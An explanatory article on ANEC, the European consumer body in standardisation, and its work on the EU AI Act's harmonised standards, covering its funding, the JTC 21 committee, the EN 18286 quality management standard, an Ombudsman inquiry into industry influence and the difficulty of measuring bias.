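# ANEC, the European consumer voice in standardisation, and the EU AI Act standards

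## What ANEC is and how a European standard gains legal force

ANEC is a Brussels association that represents consumers in the committees where experts write Europe's technical standards. It works on child safety, household appliances, accessibility, transport and several other fields, and in recent years on artificial intelligence (AI). Its AI work matters because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, relies heavily on standards. The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which are classed as such because of their use or because they are part of a regulated product. The Act states in general terms what these systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the right standards is legally presumed to comply, so the drafting process, in which ANEC takes part without a vote, determines much of what the Act requires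 in practice.

The association dates from 1995. ANEC (2025) describes itself as an international non-profit association under Belgian law, open to national consumer organisations in 34 countries. These are the 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey. Its full name was the European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation until June 2022, when a general meeting adopted new statutes and changed the name to The European Consumer Voice in Standardisation, keeping the acronym.

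The consumer organisations of each country jointly nominate one person to ANEC's General Assembly, which elects a steering committee of up to nine. According to ANEC's governance page, working groups of volunteer experts set the priorities in each field and decide what positions ANEC's representatives take in the standards committees. The group on the digital society briefs the AI experts. A small secretariat coordinates this work. EUbusiness' *ANEC*, an old profile from when the EU had 28 members, lists ten staff. In 2022 ANEC had 185 experts in 237 technical committees and working groups, who attended 579 meetings and submitted 456 sets of comments on draft standards.

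### Public money and independence

The EU pays about 95% of the public funding for ANEC's core work, and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) pays the remaining 5%. The European Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that ANEC's operating grant averaged €1.37 million a year. It also reported €833,000 for ECOS, an environmental coalition, €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC, and €1.65 million in grants for specific activities for Small Business Standards (SBS). These four are the recognised stakeholder organisations, which have special rights in standardisation under EU law.

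The grant has to cover every field in which ANEC works. Divided evenly among the 237 committees and groups in 2022, it comes to less than €6,000 each, a crude but fair indication of scale. Volunteers supplement the grant with their time, which ANEC valued at €620,000 in 2022 and which the EU and EFTA accept as a contribution in kind. The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs of the four organisations, but ANEC says it needs more. Both can be true, since a grant can cover an organisation's current work and still be too small for the work it thinks necessary.

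This dependence risks compromising ANEC, because the body that finances it also orders the standards and decides whether the results are good enough, and ANEC's job includes criticising both decisions. ANEC's *The European consumer voice in standardisation*, a self-description from about 2015, says that the consumer body must win its appointment through regular public calls for tender. The funder could therefore, in principle, choose another organisation. However, national consumer organisations nominate the General Assembly, and the volunteers in the working groups settle ANEC's positions. Public funding also means ANEC does not have to rely on the companies whose products it wants to constrain.

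ANEC criticises its funder in public. In its *Roadmap for the Standardisation Strategy* (2021), addressed to the Commission, ANEC complained that Commission departments sometimes bypass the official standards system, and it pressed the Commission to enforce the rules on inclusiveness. Published criticism cannot show what ANEC chose to leave out. ANEC also has an interest in arguing that the EU and EFTA should keep funding organisations like itself, but the argument still deserves a hearing. ANEC observed that consumer organisations in only a small minority of countries can contribute systematically to national standards work, a weakness that led to its creation in 1995 and has persisted since.

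### From legal requirement to cited standard

Since 1985, under the New Approach, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. This can leave substantial questions to the people who draft the standards. While the AI Act was still a proposal, ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* pointed out that the text did not define "unwanted bias", and that the standardisation bodies would have to fill such gaps.

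Once a law is in place, or sometimes shortly before, the Commission issues a standardisation request, a formal order to one or more of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the three private bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. It first consults the recognised stakeholder organisations, including ANEC. For AI, the Commission sent a request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act's adoption. A Commission FAQ lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law before sale). CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they involved small firms and societal groups.

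A technical committee then drafts the standards. For the AI Act, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Its working groups write the texts, and the committee takes the main decisions. European Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and warn of problems, but they do not draft or vote. The Commission holds that it has no power to interfere with the technical substance as long as the procedure follows EU law and the content meets the legal requirements.

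A finished draft goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies, the members of CEN and CENELEC in each country, collect comments from anyone with an interest and cast a first vote. A Formal Vote by the same members normally follows, and then ratification. At this point the text is a European standard, but it has no special legal effect.

That effect depends on the Commission, which compares the finished standard with the law and with its own request. In many sectors, outside experts known as HAS consultants do this check for the Commission. For AI, it has chosen to use its own staff, who will work from the consultants' checklist. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the manufacturer's competence or resources. If a standard fails, the Commission can refuse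 to endorse it, and under the AI Act it may then consider writing common specifications itself.

If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to provisions of the Act. The presumption of conformity begins only on publication. The law then treats a product that follows the standard as meeting the requirements that the standard covers. A member state or the European Parliament may later lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. ANEC has no such power under the Regulation, so it would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

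Harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request to support EU law, are voluntary, but companies have strong incentives to follow them. When a product meets such a standard, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the product has to disprove its conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to prove conformity itself. In its 2021 paper, ANEC called harmonised standards the easiest and most cost-efficient way to show conformity, and described the alternative of paying a notified body, an independent assessor, for type approval.

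ANEC dislikes that alternative. It argued that consumers would have no influence over the specifications that notified bodies apply, and that the cost would drive small firms from the market. So ANEC has a stake in keeping the standards route attractive to industry, even though it objects to how much influence industry has over the drafting.

### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

In *James Elliott Construction* (case C-613/14, 27 October 2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard, though written by a private association, forms part of EU law once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Court said the Commission must therefore subject the standardisation bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The Commission has since revised its template for requests and moved the citations from the Official Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation.

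ANEC welcomed the ruling and concluded that if standards are part of the law, rushing them through at the expense of broad consensus is harder to defend. In the same 2021 paper, it conceded that the extra checks, including those by HAS consultants, had significantly delayed citations. Manufacturers cannot benefit from the presumption until a standard is cited.

The second ruling concerned access to the text of standards. CEN and CENELEC sell standards through their national members and hold copyright in them, so readers normally have to pay to read them. The organisations Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of certain harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because their legal effects make them part of EU law and people must have free access to the law.

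Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that that principle should also cover the drafting of the AI standards, and asked for the publication of minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. The European Commission disagreed. It argued that the ruling does not apply to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that anyone can comment during the public enquiry.

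This is a coherent reading of the judgment, since the Court tied access to legal effect. It is a less satisfying answer to the complaint, because the drafters have made most of their choices by the time the enquiry opens. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

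### A seat without a vote

CEN and CENELEC currently share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended, which makes participation valuable. ANEC's claim to participate rests on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs cooperation between the standardisation organisations, the national standards bodies, the member states and the Commission. Its Article 5 requires the European standardisation organisations to facilitate the participation of under-represented groups, and an annex sets the criteria that ANEC and the other three recognised organisations meet.

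CEN and CENELEC treat ANEC as a partner organisation with additional rights. According to ANEC, it can send a representative to any of their committees or working groups, present the consumer view and give an opinion on whether a standard should be adopted. It can read working documents, propose text and comment on drafts. It also belongs to a group of societal stakeholders that reports to the two bodies' presidential committee, and it attends their general assemblies as an observer.

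The national standards bodies make the decisions. CEN and CENELEC draw their members from the same 34 countries that ANEC covers, and each member forms its position in a national "mirror committee" that follows the European work, an arrangement known as the national delegation principle. To influence a vote, rather than the text of a standard, a consumer group has to join its own country's mirror committee and persuade it. In most countries few consumer advocates have the money or expertise to do so, and ANEC concluded in 2021 that multinational industry almost exclusively shapes those countries' positions. Consumers are therefore weakest in the national committees, where votes are decided. ANEC, their best organised representative, works at European level and can only try to persuade those who vote.

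Because the system aims at consensus, a well-argued comment can change a draft long before anyone votes on it. However, the legal scholar Barend van Leeuwen argued in 2017 that ANEC lacks the staff and technical expertise to play a major role and succeeds on only a limited number of issues. The Regulation does not guarantee ANEC more influence. ANEC has criticised the Regulation's rules on inclusiveness for requiring only an effort, with no test of whether consumer views affected the result.

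These rules may soon change. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the one from 2012. As EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports, it would strengthen the duty to ensure effective participation by civil society and would create repositories giving free access to standards developed under EU law. It would also set clearer deadlines, with the aim of cutting the average development time from six years to four. (In 2021 ANEC put CEN's typical time at 24 to 30 months, so the Commission is presumably counting more of the path.)

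In 2021, ANEC argued that the Regulation needed better implementation, not revision. It now supports focused amendments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, and wants a permanent assessment structure inside the Commission to replace the HAS consultants. Its main worry is that greater speed will reduce inclusiveness. The Commission also proposes to make more use, under defined conditions, of technical specifications from outside the European system. This affects ANEC directly, since its right to a seat applies to the committees of CEN and CENELEC. ANEC has long complained that the processes behind outside specifications are often opaque and make no provision for consumers. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

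## How ANEC takes part in drafting the AI Act standards

JTC 21 divides its work among five working groups. Working group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, handles matters that concern the whole committee, such as inclusiveness and coherence among the standards. Working group 2, on operational aspects, drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Working group 3, on engineering aspects, covers technical subjects such as dataset quality and bias measurement. Working group 4 deals with foundational and societal aspects, including a framework for trustworthy AI. Working group 5 works on cybersecurity.

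ANEC has experts in all five, according to the European Commission, which called it "very active" in a written reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. The Commission had a reason to stress this, because it was answering a complaint that industry dominates the committee, but its officials attend the meetings and are well placed to know. ANEC's Digital Society working group briefs the experts.

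Keeping people in these groups costs money. ANEC warns other organisations that drafting takes a lot of time and that many will have to hire someone who understands AI systems. For its own AI work, ANEC has supplemented its core public funding with project grants from private foundations.

From 2022 to 2024 the Mercator Foundation financed a project that ANEC led with BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations. It aimed partly to recruit allies. ANEC published a guide for civil society groups that compares ways to take part in AI standardisation. A group that joins its national standards body, for example, may gain access to international drafts that JTC 21 could later adopt. It can also join ANEC's working group. Some other standards bodies, such as ETSI, admit members directly, but the Commission addressed its AI request only to CEN and CENELEC, so work elsewhere can have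 only an indirect effect.

In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund paid for an AI and consumers Task Force of nine experts from eight countries: Austria, Germany, Cyprus, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Italy. The experts met in Brussels on 28 and 29 April for training and for talks with CEN-CENELEC's management centre and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. ANEC also obtained a grant for a training session on 3 October 2025 and for a checklist that civil society groups can use when commenting on drafts.

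The Task Force works at national as well as European level, which is sensible because the national standards bodies hold the votes. An expert in Vienna or Madrid can take a point to the national mirror committee, where ANEC's Brussels staff cannot take part. But the Task Force covers only eight of the 34 countries with a vote. The timing of its funding is also awkward, because ANEC planned the Task Force's work for 2025, but the draft on risk management, arguably the most important for consumers, did not reach public enquiry until May 2026.

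### One standard from draft to law

The quality management standard, known as prEN 18286 while it was a draft, has gone through every stage. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting their products.

The Commission ruled the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act because it found basic differences between the two in what "risk" means and in what the management system is meant to achieve. JTC 21 therefore could not save time by adopting that standard and needed a European text. This gave ANEC a draft to work on in a committee where it has a right to sit.

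Working group 2 wrote the text and agreed on it on 14 October 2025. During the drafting, ANEC could propose wording and argue against others' proposals. The group works by consensus, so ANEC had to persuade the other experts but did not need a vote. The Commission also pressed for changes. In February 2025 about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

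iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue, reproduces the opening pages of the draft that resulted. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. It has sections on data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and its definition of a complaint includes any claim that a system has caused harm. An annex describes how a provider can consult interested parties about fundamental rights, including the people whom its system affects.

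For a consumer organisation, that annex is one of the most interesting parts of the draft. It is labelled "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. ANEC may have asked for the annex, asked unsuccessfully for it to be binding, or had nothing to do with it. The working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which organisation proposed a clause.

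The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, giving the national standards bodies twelve weeks to vote and comment. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including ANEC and ETUC, that could also send comments. ANEC could therefore comment both directly and indirectly, through the Task Force's members and other national consumer groups. The indirect route takes more work, but a comment is harder to ignore when it comes from a country that can also vote no.

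The national bodies also decided the formal approval vote, which iTeh Standards records as closing on 11 June 2026. ANEC's opinion did not count towards the result. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July. At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard in support of the Act. This was about six months earlier than the publication date of 31 January 2027 given in iTeh Standards' earlier catalogue entry, *prEN 18286* (2025).

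The Commission made the last decision when it published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date on which the standard became applicable, exactly a year after working group 2 agreed on the draft. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. Providers that follow EN 18286 can now rely on the presumption of conformity for the parts of Article 17 that it covers. The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

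The standard covers how a company organises itself. Other standards, which are less advanced, deal with how much risk is acceptable in a product and how accurate or secure an AI system must be. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026. In July CEN-CENELEC still described the standards on cybersecurity and logging as part of a future set. The experts had agreed on the logging draft before the one on quality management, but Smith noted that the ballot on logging would start later.

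The standards also depend on each other. The enquiry draft on quality management referred readers to an annex of the risk management standard for the scope of fundamental rights, and that standard was still a working draft at the time. So ANEC can still influence what quality management means in practice by commenting on the risk management standard.

### The fast track of October 2025

In the month prEN 18286 went to enquiry, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the remaining work. Small drafting groups would finish six delayed drafts, and a draft that passed the public enquiry vote could be published without a Formal Vote. Experts in JTC 21 objected, and CEN and CENELEC defended the decision.

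The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and had urged the two bodies to act. It was not planning to write common specifications at that stage, but it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Late standards are therefore a problem for ANEC, because its seat in JTC 21 gives it no part in writing Commission guidance, and following that guidance gives a company no presumption of conformity.

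The small drafting groups are probably the more serious problem for ANEC. It has spent years getting experts into every working group, where they can follow arguments as they develop and suggest compromises. If a handful of people rewrite a draft elsewhere, ANEC has less influence unless one of its experts is in that smaller group. It can still comment afterwards, but by then the drafters have chosen a structure and may have little time to change it.

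Dropping the Formal Vote also weakens ANEC, even though ANEC has no vote itself. Normally the working group revises the text between the enquiry and the Formal Vote, and ANEC can check how the group handled its comments. If the group has rejected an important one, ANEC can ask sympathetic countries to oppose the final text. Without the Formal Vote, countries approve the text before they know how the drafters will deal with the comments, so ANEC has much less bargaining power.

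It is unclear how much the change has mattered in practice. The quality management standard went through a formal approval vote, so it did not take the shortcut. The drafts that were furthest behind are a better test, because both measures could apply to the same text. A small group could write it, and the enquiry vote could be its only vote.

### Allies with different interests

All four recognised stakeholder organisations follow JTC 21, though with very different levels of effort. ETUC, the trade union confederation, takes part in several working groups and leads the task group on inclusiveness. SBS, which represents small firms, holds the convenorship of working group 2, so it chairs the group responsible for three of the main standards. ECOS, the environmental coalition, seems to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions, according to the European Commission. (The enquiry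 draft on quality management nevertheless has a section on environmental sustainability.)

JTC 21 set up the Inclusiveness task group in January 2023, on a joint initiative of SBS and ETUC. The group began in working group 2 and later moved to working group 1 because its subject affects the whole committee. An ETUC representative has chaired it from the start, and an ANEC representative had become co-chair by February 2026. SBS, some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission take part in its monthly meetings.

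The task group's most visible product is ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers AI standardisation in Europe and internationally. The newsletter had reached its eleventh edition by November 2025, and CEN-CENELEC put its subscribers at about 500. It is one of the few regular sources on JTC 21's work for people outside the committee. The task group has also proposed ways to make the process more inclusive, but these are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login.

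The co-chair role gives ANEC a say in how the committee treats under-represented groups, but no authority over the technical text of a standard. SBS's convenorship is closer to the drafting, since a convenor runs the meetings and guides the experts towards consensus. However, SBS is not a reliable ally for consumers, because its members include firms that will have to comply with the standards and may want simpler and cheaper requirements where ANEC wants stricter ones. The two organisations agree most easily about access to the process, where both are at a disadvantage to large companies.

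ANEC has potential allies outside the four. The Commission names these groups as active participants: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the European network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms. They are likely to care about discrimination and harm to users for many of the same reasons as ANEC.

### Does industry dominate the committee?

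ANEC's guide for civil society groups, written while the Act was still a proposal, states that industry sends "the vast majority" of the experts who draft AI standards. The most detailed public evidence is in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the Ombudsman. Of the 143 JTC 21 members the group counted, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society.

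The Commission cites a questionnaire whose results appear to contradict this. The Inclusiveness task group sent it to the committee's experts on 14 March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented, among other things. According to the Commission, the answers showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

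Neither count covers every member. There is no public list of members, and even the committee's internal platform shows only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore relied on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in the work. Its sample may lean towards people who advertise their role, as consultants have good reason to do. The questionnaire's result depends on which experts chose to answer and how they described their own interests. People who care about diversity may well have been more willing to reply.

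The two counts also use different categories, which may explain most of the disagreement. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with companies, reasoning that consultants may be working for corporate clients. The questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose. Everyone outside companies and consultancies makes up 45% of Corporate Europe Observatory's count, while the comparable share in the questionnaire is above 50%. Reclassifying a modest number of consultants would close the gap.

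On either count, ANEC's phrase "the vast majority" looks too strong for JTC 21 in 2025. But the Commission's answer doesn't show that consumers are well represented, because its combined figure includes public authorities and academics, who don't necessarily argue for consumers. Corporate Europe Observatory's 9% for all of civil society, which would be 13 people, is more informative on that point. A headcount also leaves out how many hours each person can give. An engineer whose employer pays for standards work can attend every meeting and draft text between meetings, while a volunteer often can't.

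The Commission also defends industry's role on principle, arguing that the work needs people with technical and industrial experience and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for including many industry experts, but a weaker one about balance, because the people whom high-risk AI systems affect also have a stake in the standards and cannot choose whether a company follows them.

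### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory submitted its complaint on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It asked for minutes, working documents and affiliations to be published, for consultants to disclose their clients, and for the Commission to secure a better balance of interests. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

An earlier exchange had prompted the complaint. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle of the standardisation organisations. It also said that it was not responsible for the content those organisations produce or for how they produce it. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found this hard to reconcile with recent case law. She opened the inquiry with a letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness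 and accountability*, in which she asked thirteen questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail. It said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Although the Commission says inclusiveness is one of its priorities, it had no official statistics on how many experts represented industry, civil society or other groups.

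The Commission rejected the comparison with its expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the same rule in JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a persuasive argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one against disclosure, since publishing an expert's employer would exclude nobody. The Commission's only comment on disclosure was that someone would have to assess its effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. A list of participants seems unlikely to reduce sales of standards.

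In the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but wrote that important issues remained. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standardisation organisations.

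The European Ombudsman made her decision on 25 November 2026 and announced it two days later. She found no maladministration, according to her office's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standardisation organisations accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. She also stressed the importance of transparency and made suggestions, encouraging the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the organisations' procedures more open.

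The complaint was at most a partial success, because the Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission and she asked it only to encourage CEN and CENELEC to make changes. ANEC already sees the documents that the complainant wanted published, but greater openness would give it a public record of which consumer proposals the drafters accepted or rejected.

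## What ANEC wants the standards to require

ANEC stated its basic demand within weeks of JTC 21's creation, in its comments on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. It wrote that a standard is effective only if its provisions are "clear, unambiguous and replicable" (ANEC, 2021). Readers should understand a provision in the same way, and assessors who test the same system should reach the same result. ANEC was thinking mainly of security, where breaches take many forms, so an assessor needs objective, measurable requirements to decide whether a system complies. It expected compliance to be particularly difficult to assess for the systems in the Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

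In the same comments, ANEC asked for things that are much harder to measure. It regretted that the proposal did not expressly require non-discrimination and fairness, although the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI, in which ANEC sat, had done so. It also wanted providers to build in ways for consumers to report a problem and obtain a remedy. ANEC's 2025 factsheet, *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, repeated the call for clear and measurable requirements and applied it to a system's whole life. In it, ANEC asked for trustworthy conduct at every step and for outcomes that meet the Act's requirements, so good procedures alone would not be enough.

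The European Commission wants much the same, but in its checklist for standards it tells drafters both to rule out arbitrary choices and to avoid interpreting legal requirements. Both criteria are reasonable, but they conflict when the law leaves a term undefined. To rule out arbitrary choices about what counts as "bias", for example, drafters would have to define it, which means interpreting the law. The Commission already applied the checklist in its February 2025 review of the drafts.

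### Why fairness is hard to measure

Product standards traditionally deal with physical hazards. A laboratory can pull on a toy bear's eye with a set force and see whether it comes off. Experts may argue about the right force, but they agree on what the test measures and why it matters. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest to compliance with fundamental rights.

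There is no agreed threshold for acceptable bias. Article 10 of the proposal required an examination for "possible biases" without defining bias. The adopted Act is more specific, referring to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It does not specify how to measure these biases or how much is too much.

A hypothetical lender has built its own AI system to assess loan applications. The system approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 100 in another. The gap is 15 percentage points, and the second group's approval rate is 75% of the first group's.

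If the standard only requires the lender to document the gap, the lender records the two rates and explains how it calculated them. An auditor can repeat the calculation, so the clause meets ANEC's 2021 test, but it would still meet that test if the system had approved only ten people in the second group. Once the Commission has cited the standard, the lender has the presumption of conformity, and an authority that finds the gap unacceptable has to prove a breach of the Act. Rejected applicants could still sue under equality law, which the presumption does not affect, but they would first have to find out about the gap.

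If the standard instead sets a limit of ten percentage points, the lender fails and has to change the system. The clause is still as replicable, and it now affects the outcome, as ANEC asks in its factsheet. But a system with a nine-point gap would get the presumption of conformity whatever the cause of the gap. The lender could also comply by approving five fewer people in the first group, without helping anyone in the second.

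The choice of measure matters as much as the limit. Suppose that 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second would have repaid their loans, and that everyone the system approved was among them. It then approved 75% of the reliable borrowers in each group, and a standard that compared those rates would find no gap at all. Whether this is the fairer comparison depends partly on why fewer people in the second group could repay, which isn't an engineering question. (In practice the lender could only estimate these rates, because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

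Numerical limits exist elsewhere. In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted hiring guidelines under which a selection rate below four fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender would fall below that threshold. But public agencies chose the figure and used it as a signal for further inquiry. A limit in a harmonised standard would come from a private committee and would give a legal advantage to every company that met it.

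ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, says in a discussion paper on fairness that choices of metrics, thresholds and correction methods cannot be entirely standardised, because they depend on the context, the available data and the objectives. A standard could allow for this by requiring the lender to set and justify its own limit in advance and then test against it. That would demand more than documentation, but the lender would be assessing itself against a limit it had chosen.

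JTC 21 was slow to reach these questions. In November 2025, ETUC reported that the committee tentatively expected in December a working draft of its standard on managing bias.

### The Fundamental Rights Checklist

In *How can AI standards deal with the risks to Fundamental Rights* (2025), an announcement of a public webinar that April, ANEC asked whether fundamental rights can be standardised at all. It acknowledged that people involved in the process disagree about how standards affect rights and how to assess the effect.

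ANEC responded with a Fundamental Rights Checklist, which it presented at a second webinar on 3 October 2025. According to ANEC's *Fundamental Rights and AI Standards* (2025), consumer and civil society groups can use it to assess any AI standard, during drafting or after publication. The speakers included Patricia Shaw, an AI governance consultant, and two of ANEC's representatives in JTC 21. Helen Tueni covers risk management, quality management and cybersecurity for ANEC, and Brian Tranter covers trustworthiness. The speakers also presented a case study on AI in financial services, which ETUC says illustrates how hard it is to balance risk management, bias prevention and trustworthiness.

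During a public enquiry, the checklist could help a volunteer who knows consumer law but not statistics notice a missing protection. But it can't settle the lender's case. If a reviewer objects that a draft sets no limit on the gap, the drafters can answer that the Act doesn't set one either.

In February 2026 ANEC (2026) held another webinar with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, about the agency's report on high-risk AI. The agency had interviewed providers and users of AI systems in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. Such evidence can help drafters identify risks to rights, although consumer lending was not among the fields covered.

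### Who should settle questions of rights

While the Act was still a proposal, ANEC argued that standards bodies should not make such decisions at all. *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, a paper by the digital rights network EDRi, written with ANEC and the European Disability Forum, proposed limiting AI standards to technical performance, documentation and processes. It named the clause on bias as one where drafters might end up interpreting fundamental rights. It also called for organisations that use AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, because many harms depend on the context of use and a provider cannot foresee them all. The adopted Act requires some of these organisations to do so, including those that use AI to score people's credit.

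This position is hard to reconcile with ANEC's call for measurable outcomes. Under the joint paper's reasoning, a standard may require the invented lender to document its gap but may not set how large a gap is acceptable. ANEC can hold both views only if someone with democratic authority sets that limit, and the legislators did not set one.

ANEC and BEUC commissioned a study of the wider problem from Hans Micklitz, a professor at the European University Institute in Florence. In *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, Micklitz (2023) assumes that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise. He therefore doesn't discuss whether the EU should have regulated AI in this way. He considers leaving the system alone, amending Regulation 1025/2012, or amending the digital laws themselves, then drafts a "Standardisation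 Governance Act" that sets firm limits on what standards may cover. The opinions are his own, but ANEC and BEUC adopted the proposed act's name and several of his ideas.

Six months later, ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) proposed to rename and amend the Regulation. Under the proposal, harmonised standards could not define or interpret ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and would have to stay out of religion, ideology and matters reserved for employers and trade unions. The two groups suggested drawing on the German standards body's own rules for these limits.

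A non-binding recital in the Regulation already says that legislators should define requirements precisely enough to prevent standards bodies from misinterpreting them. ANEC and BEUC also wanted to make this an obligation and have the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews its impact assessments, check before publication whether a bill left lawmaking to standards bodies. Under such a rule, the Commission would probably have had to rewrite the bias clause before proposing the AI Act.

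*Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, makes the same criticism as consumer groups. It warns that the Act risks relying too heavily on private governance, at the expense of democratic oversight and fundamental rights.

The European Commission replies that it assesses standards before citing them and that member states and the European Parliament have the right to object.

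These safeguards protect against a standard that contradicts the law, but they work less well where the law is vague, because the Commission then has little to compare the standard with. A formal objection comes only after citation, when companies may already be relying on the text. The reviewers' expertise is another weakness. The Commission says that its AI Office has in-house knowledge of AI and standardisation and can call on the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. The permanent team that ANEC wants would also include specialists in law, consumer protection, accessibility and social impact, which would be a clear improvement for a question like the lender's gap.

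### ANEC's reasons for taking part, and the reform of the Regulation

ANEC is trying to change the standardisation system while also taking part in it. BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page about its joint project with ANEC, lists the project's activities under two headings, "Changing the system" and "Working within the current system". The legal study comes under the first heading, and the work of ANEC's expert in the AI working groups comes under the second. ANEC takes part because, as its guide for civil society groups explains, the working groups make important decisions on definitions such as "unwanted bias", and on privacy, accuracy and transparency. Taking part does allow others to cite ANEC's presence as evidence that the process is inclusive, as the Commission did in its reply to the Ombudsman. It still seems worthwhile, since the groups would have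 made these decisions and drafted the standards without ANEC.

ANEC has since moderated some of its demands for reform. Its later summary no longer proposes a new name for the law but keeps the main principle: standards must not decide fundamental rights, legislators must define the essential requirements, and requests to the standards bodies must be clear and complete before work begins. ANEC now asks for controlled read-only access to harmonised standards in all EU languages, a more cautious request than the "free accessibility" it sought in 2024.

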